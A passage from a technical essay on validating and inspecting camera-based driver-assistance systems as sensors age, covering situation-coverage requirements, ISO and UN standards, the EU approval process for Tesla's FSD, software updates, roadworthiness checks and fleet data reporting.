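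*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such factors into requirements. Experts first select the factors that matter for the task and give each one a few states, such as normal, low or high for a lens scratch. A table then lists the combinations of states that the experts consider possible. This approach, called situation coverage, measures how many of the relevant situations the developers have considered.

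Each row of the table becomes the condition for a requirement. In their example, the car is 50 metres from a crossing, and the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position under all the conditions in the row. The first row describes a camera without any degradation, and a later one has a lightly scratched lens. The factors fall into five groups:

| Group | Examples | Combinations |
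|---|---|---|
| Differences between parts | Misalignment, impure lens material | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, lens degradation | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions, vehicle impact | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Windscreen distortion, unstable power | 24 |

The main advantage of this approach is that an engineer can see which rows the car has not passed, and the maker can restrict the function under those conditions. A monitor that recognised a heavily scratched lens could then apply the restriction automatically.

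The five tables contain 252 combinations in total, but each table combines only factors from the same group. Scratches are in the usage group and low light is in the environment group, so no table includes a scratched lens in low light. Combining all five tables would produce about 81 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge this problem of scale and leave the choice of the most critical combinations to future work.

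Another weakness is that the states are defined circularly. A scratch counts as "low" if the network can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection, so a requirement to detect pedestrians reliably through a highly scratched lens contradicts the definition. The same scratch could also change from "low" to "high" after a software update. A physical measure, such as the share of light that the scratch scatters, would avoid both problems.

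Shahbeigi and colleagues also exclude factors that only slow the camera or make it drop images, since these do not change what an image shows. That seems a mistake for a moving car, because a delay of 0.6 seconds tripled the odds of a collision in the simulated junction described earlier.

The example requirement does not state how many pedestrians the detector may miss. Under a strict reading, a single miss would violate it. If the maker permits 1 dangerous miss per 10 million km, demonstrating this for each of the 252 rows would take about 7.6 billion km of testing. The tables are therefore better suited to planning track tests and simulations than to statistical proof on the road. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the method in a position paper without experiments, so nobody yet knows whether it finds dangerous conditions that an experienced test engineer would overlook.

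### What the standards require

ISO 21448 defines an acceptance criterion as the level of risk that is no longer unreasonable, for example one accident per X km, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is the test result used to argue that the system meets that criterion, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. In the invented fleet, the acceptance criterion would be 1 dangerous miss per 10 million km, and the validation target would be 30 million km without a dangerous miss.

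ISO leaves X and Y to the maker. It says that validation targets depend on the market and the driving scenarios, and that one acceptance criterion may need several targets. A maker could therefore set separate targets for clean and dirty sensors, but could also set a single target for average driving.

An acceptance criterion can be based on what drivers can control instead of on a number of accidents. ISO's other example compares an unwanted intervention by a lane-keeping system with an equivalent gust of side wind, which drivers can demonstrably control. A maker could treat steering errors from a slightly misaligned camera in the same way. However, this argument fails for a car without a driver, and it doesn't cover a failure to detect a pedestrian.

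On degraded inputs, ISO notes that several conditions can build up gradually until they trigger hazardous behaviour. A windscreen that gets more scratched each winter fits this description. The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after customers start using the function, with topics to observe and a process for resolving problems.

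*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. ISO states that it cannot give detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because AI has so many uses and the technology is changing so quickly. Each project instead needs its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that its AI is safe enough. The document covers how to define the permitted inputs, how to design metrics and thresholds, and what role quantitative targets play alongside qualitative arguments. For systems in operation, it covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and renewed validation and approval after retraining.

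ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A neural network that checks the camera for dirt therefore needs its own evidence, just like the pedestrian detector it protects. All About Industries' *Creating Trust in AI-Driven Vehicles* sums up the approach by saying that no single metric or final test report can establish that AI is safe. This is sensible, but two makers could set very different limits for the same dirty camera and both follow ISO/PAS 8800. An annex to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) applies the approach to automated driving.

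UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the US safety organisation UL, also requires a structured argument, which it calls a safety case. It adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In the invented fleet without a monitor, one claim would be that the sensors are dirty for at most 11 per cent of the distance. If field data showed 15 per cent, the average would be about 1.2 dangerous misses per 10 million km. With the indicator, the maker would detect the problem before enough accidents had happened to reveal it.

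Such indicators suit slow degradation particularly well because dirt and contrast are much easier to measure than rare accidents. They work only if the link between the indicator and the risk is correct. In a 2022 thesis, Gauerhof was sceptical about UL 4600, describing it as not yet established and still under revision.

### Incomplete lists and sharp limits

No list of conditions will be complete. Shahbeigi and colleagues, for example, leave out reflections that create ghost images of objects. Cars will also meet combinations that no expert listed, such as tree sap, low sun and a wet road, and a requirement for each listed condition will not cover them.

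The maker can estimate how many future errors will come from causes missing from its list. Suppose engineers have traced 200 perception errors to their causes, and 6 of those causes have occurred only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 6 in 200, or 3 per cent, of future errors will have a cause that is not yet listed. The maker can reserve part of the permitted risk for these causes and add them to the list as they appear. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so a record from two-year-old cars is of little use for estimating errors in the same cars at the age of twelve.

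A limit on the overall risk also covers unlisted conditions, as long as they occur in the test drives or field data. An incomplete list is therefore a reason to keep an overall limit in addition to the separate limits for listed conditions. The list is still worth keeping, because a maker that had never listed dirty sensors would not have tested them.

Another objection to fixed thresholds is that their exact values are partly arbitrary. Danger does not suddenly increase when the rate of dangerous misses rises from 1 to 1.1 per 10 million km, or when a camera's contrast falls from 50 to 49 per cent. But part of a threshold is not arbitrary. For example, the camera's range must at least cover the car's stopping distance. As the range decreases, the car can slow down in steps instead of switching from normal driving to a full stop at a single value.

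How many misses to permit remains a value judgement. ISO 21448 defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which does not give engineers a number. Berk and colleagues cite a German ethics commission that considers automated driving justifiable only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. This comparison is a better basis for the limit. However, most human driving takes place in good conditions, and people also drive worse in fog or behind a dirty windscreen. A maker should therefore compare its car with human drivers in the same conditions, as far as accident data allow.

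A somewhat arbitrary limit is still useful if the maker sets it before the tests. Otherwise, the maker could choose whatever limit its cars meet, and lower the standard a little each time an older car fails.

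## Checks and rules during a vehicle's service life

A limit that a maker sets before the tests is of little use if nobody checks ageing cars against it. In Europe, an authority examines a new model before it goes on sale, and an inspector examines each car some years later. In between, the car may receive several software updates, a new windscreen and a repaired bumper.

### Approval in good light

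In the European Union, a national authority tests examples of a new model and grants a type approval, which covers every car built to that design. UN regulations supply many of the technical requirements. UN Regulation No 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars, requires track tests on a dry road, with more than 2,000 lux of daylight when the target is a pedestrian. Testers must not drive towards or away from a low sun. These conditions make the results repeatable but exclude the light and weather in which cameras do worst.

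Regulation 152 also requires a warning about non-electrical failures such as sensor blindness and misalignment, but only when the car detects them.

UN Regulation No 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. These systems must respond to weather that shortens their view, for instance by slowing down or handing control to the driver. The driver normally has 10 seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. The maker must also provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum during the vehicle's life. For a system limited to 60 km/h, the minimum range ahead is 46 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road needs 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so a sensor that just meets the minimum could lose about a fifth of its range and the car could still stop before hitting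 a stationary obstacle.

This requirement applies to old cars, but the maker has to meet it before any car in the series is old. The evidence therefore has to come from accelerated ageing or calculation, and researchers still lack an agreed procedure for ageing a lidar.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the system in a driverless vehicle to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain and to reach a minimal risk condition. UN Regulation No 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, in which the driver remains the fallback.

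The United States has no approval authority for cars, and manufacturers certify their own. The federal standard on emergency braking, as issued in 2024, applies to new cars from September 2029. It includes pedestrian tests in the dark and requires a warning when the car detects that a blocked sensor keeps it from meeting the standard. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and planned to apply it from 2027.

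### Tesla's application in Europe

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) conflicts with Regulation 171 in several respects, but the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved it on 10 April 2026 under an EU procedure for new technology. The approval is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) explains that the applicant must show at least the same level of safety as the existing rules provide.

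Tesla's *Article 39*, named after the legal basis of the procedure, summarises the exemptions as five requests. Two let the car start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one on motorways and one on other roads. The other three concern manoeuvres while the driver seems inattentive, faster cornering, and speeds above the detected limit. None concerns visibility or sensor condition.

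EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. Traficom expected the vote in October 2026, but it did not take place. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the responsible committee had discussed the system on 30 June without voting, and that its agenda for 6 October allowed only 25 minutes for further discussion. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next meeting then moved from 1 to 15 December. The draft agenda for that day includes the words "with possible vote", according to CNA's *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting*.

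The majority is close but not certain. Twelve countries already allow the system, and together they have about 29 per cent of the EU's population, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026). Germany has promised its support, and France's transport minister did the same on 4 December, according to Reuters' *La France va soutenir l'autorisation de la technologie de conduite autonome*. Together they have 33.65 per cent of the population, by the figures in Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving*. If all 14 countries vote yes, they reach about 63 per cent, so a majority needs at least one more. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, citing the Danish road authority, reports that after a rejection the Dutch approval would lapse within six months and the national approvals based on it would end.

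### Speed, the name and the driver's eyes

Visibility played only a small part in the public dispute. The June and October meetings dealt with the system's name, data on its use, and how far it may exceed the speed limit, according to Infobae. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns* cites a person familiar with Sweden's position who expected Sweden to say yes only if Tesla removed the speeding function. Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, cut the permitted margin above the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, and tightened driver monitoring, according to Ta Nea's *Tesla* (2026).

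None of these published changes concerns fog, glare or dirty cameras. Some unpublished ones might, because the French minister did not describe the changes France had asked for (Lautier, *Tesla FSD : feu vert de la France avant le vote européen*).

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes emails in which Jukka Juhola of Traficom asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Norway has no vote in the EU, but its road authority plans to examine how Tesla's system performs in Nordic weather, road surface and visibility conditions, according to EVwire.

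Finland nevertheless recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November. According to Dawn.fi's *Teslan Avustettu ajo sai luvan Suomen teille* (2026), Traficom warned at the same time that snow, slush or dirt on the cameras weakens the system and can stop it from working. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual, contains a similar warning about low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog. Such warnings leave the decision to the driver, and an authority cannot test compliance with them as it could with a rule that the system must return control to the driver when visibility falls below 80 metres.

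Traficom says the system's primary means of managing risk is a driver who actively monitors it and intervenes. Intervening is harder with hands off the wheel, it says, because the driver must first move their hands to a wheel that may be turning, while watching the traffic. Some Teslas also have an unusually shaped wheel. On a slippery road, a sudden mistake leaves little time to take hold of the wheel.

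The decision will also affect other manufacturers. If the Commission authorises the approval, it must adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Every manufacturer can then use those rules. If they omit a requirement on visibility or worn sensors, no manufacturer using them would have to meet it.

### Twenty-four million kilometres in spring

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, some in extreme weather, as well as data from 1.8 million km of European driving. These tests were much broader than the dry, well-lit runs of Regulation 152. But RDW has not published the results, and its general manager told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively". The European Transport Safety Council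 sent RDW a list of questions six days after the approval, according to ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 km per car, all between April and June, so the figure includes no winter driving. It is not clear how much of the distance the cars drove with the system switched on, or what RDW counts as relevant. Even if the system was active throughout, the true rate could still be as high as one relevant incident per 8 million km (at 95 per cent confidence).

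Tesla's own statistics cover far more driving. In North America, cars with FSD engaged had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that these figures do not control for weather, road surface or lighting, and that drivers may choose to engage FSD in easier situations.

In an invented example, the crash rate is 1 per million km in clear weather and 5 in fog, whether the system or a person is driving. If 5 per cent of the distance driven with the system engaged is in fog, compared with 20 per cent of the manual distance, the average rates are 1.2 with the system and 1.8 without it. The system appears to cut crashes by a third, although it makes no difference in either condition. This effect alone probably doesn't explain a reduction of 69 per cent, but it means the figures cannot show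 how the system performs in fog.

Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. It separated the results by weather and time of day, and reports no safety-critical events. These tests are better evidence about driving in rain and darkness, but still weak evidence about worn cars, since a maker's test vehicles are probably fairly new and well maintained.

### A new version in an old car

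UN Regulation No 156 governs software updates. The maker must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number, readable through the diagnostic socket, links the software in a car to its approval.

On 16 November 2026, for example, RDW approved an update to Tesla's system. According to Lautier, the update warns distracted drivers earlier during a manoeuvre and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. TechCentral.ie reports that nobody in the United States approves driver-assistance software in advance. In its investigation of Tesla, NHTSA therefore had to ask when the company had released an update to its visibility monitor.

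Requiring approval before release can keep an obviously worse version from reaching customers, but only if it is worse in the conditions that the authority retests. To cover wear, the authority could keep five windscreens with measured amounts of haze and pitting and use each for 20 runs towards a pedestrian dummy. A hundred runs per update would be a lot of work, but reasonable for an authority that drove a thousand for the first approval. Twenty runs without a miss rule out only a miss rate above about 14 per cent, so the test would catch only large losses in performance.

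Cars already on the road can receive Tesla's system as an update. Traficom sees no need to inspect them first, because the approval authority has already assessed the type of car with the new software. That is legally consistent, but the assessment covers the design, not the condition of a particular car, such as a worn windscreen. The risk is small for now, since Traficom put the age of the compatible cars in Finland at about two years, but it will grow as they get older.

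Traficom also examined how the approval took wear and tear into account, but its statement of June 2026 does not give a result. Traficom does note that Tesla's maintenance programme, unlike those of other makers, includes no regular condition inspections. Under EU law a car may go four years before its first official inspection, so the owner may be the only person who looks at the glass in front of the cameras during that time.

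### Lowered suspension and new glass

Finland makes an exception for altered cars. Dawn.fi reports that a Tesla with a lowering kit or an unusual tyre size may need an inspection before it can use the system. Lowering a car unevenly tilts its camera, which can distort distance estimates. If a kit lowers the front by 3 cm and the rear by 1 cm on a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase, the camera tilts downwards by about 0.4 degrees. By the geometry described earlier, a pedestrian 50 metres away would then appear to be about 66 metres away if the tilt were not corrected. Lowering the whole car evenly by 3 cm would shift the estimate by only about 1 metre.

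Tyres 5 per cent larger in diameter turn more slowly, so a car that calculates its speed from the wheels reads 50 km/h when it is travelling at 52.5 km/h. Its braking distance is then 10 per cent longer than the software expects. Cars can often correct such errors by comparing the wheel speed with satellite positioning or the movement of the camera image.

Replacing a windscreen can tilt the camera's view as much as fitting a lowering kit, but it is an ordinary repair and does not normally lead to an official inspection. Calibration is left to the workshop, which follows the maker's instructions. The diagnostic tool then typically confirms that the camera found its target and that the correction was within the permitted range. This checks the camera's aim, but not whether the glass has ripples away from the target or an unsuitable coating that scatters light.

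Requiring the calibration record to be kept would cost little. If it included the camera's angle before and after the correction, an inspector could see that the workshop had done the calibration, and the maker could learn how far cameras drift in normal use. A radar behind a repaired bumper needs more than a record of its aim, because filler weakens the signal without changing the sensor's aim. The workshop would also have to measure the echo from a standard reflector.

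### The warning lamp at the inspection

After the first inspection, EU rules require another at least every two years, and many countries test more often. Inspectors measure braking force on rollers and look for rust, but for electronic systems they rely largely on warning lamps. UN Regulation No 131, on emergency braking in lorries and buses, is typical in requiring that an inspector be able to confirm the system works by switching the vehicle on and looking at its failure warning lamp.

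German inspectors also plug an adapter into the diagnostic socket to read values such as the steering angle or wheel speeds, which they can compare with what the car is actually doing. For driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426 requires an electronic interface through which inspectors can check the system's functionality and the integrity of its software. A version number can show that a car has missed an update or has unapproved software.

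The warning lamp and the fault codes both come from the car's own monitoring, so they give an inspector no independent evidence of a slow decline. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 cars have a camera whose range has become too short, and that the monitor detects 12 of them. The inspector can find those 12, but their owners have probably seen the lamp already. The other 18 pass, and the new certificate may make their drivers more confident than before.

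In April 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the roadworthiness rules to require yearly inspections for cars and vans more than ten years old and to add checks of driver assistance, electronic safety systems and software integrity. Yearly inspections would cut the average time that a detectable fault goes unnoticed from about twelve months to six. They would make no difference to faults that the test cannot detect, so the choice of checks matters more than how often they are done.

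In a functional test, the sensor has to measure something known. In the simplest version, the inspector places a target in front of the car and reads out where the camera or radar locates it. At 5 metres, a camera that has turned by 0.3 degrees misplaces the target by only 2.6 cm, so the inspector has to position the car and the target to within about a centimetre, which is harder in a busy inspection hall than in a calibration bay.

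Testing for haze requires a target with less contrast than a bold black-and-white board, which even a badly worn camera can detect from 5 metres away. The inspector could display stripes of decreasing contrast and record the faintest ones the camera can still distinguish. If the camera could distinguish stripes of 4 per cent contrast when new but now needs 8 per cent, its image has lost half its contrast. Repeating the test with a bright lamp shining onto the windscreen from the side would reveal pitting.

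Such a test measures the glass and the camera but not the network, which may have changed since the last inspection. The maker would therefore have to publish how much contrast loss the network tolerates in each software version. A track test with a moving pedestrian dummy would cover everything from the camera to the brakes, but it takes space and time, and one successful stop is little evidence about how often the system fails in rare cases.

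### Monthly reports and slow decline

Regulation 171 requires makers to report on how Level 2 systems operate after approval. For the time being, RDW requires these reports from Tesla monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate further or impose measures. According to Ta Nea, France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and prompt evaluation of drivers' comments. In the United States, makers must report certain crashes in which driver assistance was active shortly before the impact.

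These reports are good at revealing a sudden problem, such as an update that makes many cars brake for shadows, but gradual wear is much harder to see. Suppose a fleet normally has 40 reportable crashes a month. If 5 per cent of the cars then crash three times as often because their windscreens are badly pitted, the monthly total rises from 40 to 44, while chance alone moves it by about 6 in either direction. If the maker reported crashes of cars with pitted windscreens separately, that count would rise from 2 to 6, which would happen by chance only about once in 60 months.

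Sorting the reports better would therefore help more than publishing them more often. A useful report would break down its data by windscreen age, time since the last calibration, software version, light and weather. Most makers know the software version of each connected car but not whether an independent workshop has replaced the windscreen.

Measurements from ordinary driving, such as how far away the camera first detects road signs, can reveal wear well before crashes do. A car passes many thousands of signs a year, so its own data would clearly show a decline in detection distance over three winters. The maker could notify the owner, and an inspector could read the same trend in a few seconds.

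Fleet data also miss more problems as cars age. Tesla charges a monthly subscription for FSD, and an owner who finds that it works badly behind old glass may cancel. That car then disappears from the statistics, and the remaining cars make the system look better than it is. Drivers who take over early in fog also make it look better, because they prevent the crash that would have exposed the problem.

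### Who may read the data, and who pays

Europe's carmakers have long argued that outside companies should receive vehicle data through the makers' own servers, because every direct connection gives attackers another way in. Independent workshops object that this lets a competitor decide what they may repair and at what price. Inspection bodies also want direct access, because inspectors who get the measurements from the maker's server rely on the company whose product they are inspecting.

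The makers' security argument is strongest for workshops, which have to write to a control unit when they calibrate a camera. In October 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU limited the argument even for workshops. The windscreen repairer Carglass and the workshop chain A.T.U. had sued FCA Italy, the maker of Fiat cars, which required registration and a connection to its server before it allowed full diagnostic access. The court ruled that a maper may not impose conditions that the EU's approval regulation does not contain. The security argument is rather weak for inspections, because an inspector only has to read data. A read-only connection could not change the car's software, and digitally signing the values would make them hard to tamper with.

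Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. RDW says it cannot always disclose details because makers share commercially sensitive information with it during approval. Rivals would learn something about a maker's technology from a table of how much lost contrast each network version tolerates. The maker could instead supply only a pass mark for each version, after the approval authority has checked the mark.

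Makers and motorists object to the cost of testing, and the strength of that objection depends on how common degraded sensors are. In a country with 10 million inspections a year, an extra test at €10 costs €100 million. If 1 per cent of the cars have a seriously degraded sensor and the test finds 90 per cent of them, it finds 90,000 cars, at a cost of about €1,100 for each one found. If the test also wrongly fails 1 per cent of the good cars, another 99,000 owners pay for a repair or a second test they did not need. More than half of all failures are then false.

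If one car in a thousand were degraded, each real finding would cost about €11,000 and more than nine in ten failures would be false. No published survey of ordinary old cars shows which figure is closer to the truth, and the Virginia Tech researchers found too few worn parts to tell. Inspectors could find out by running the contrast test on a few thousand cars over ten years old, without failing any of them. If the problem is concentrated in cars with old or recently replaced windscreens, testing only those cars would avoid most of the cost.
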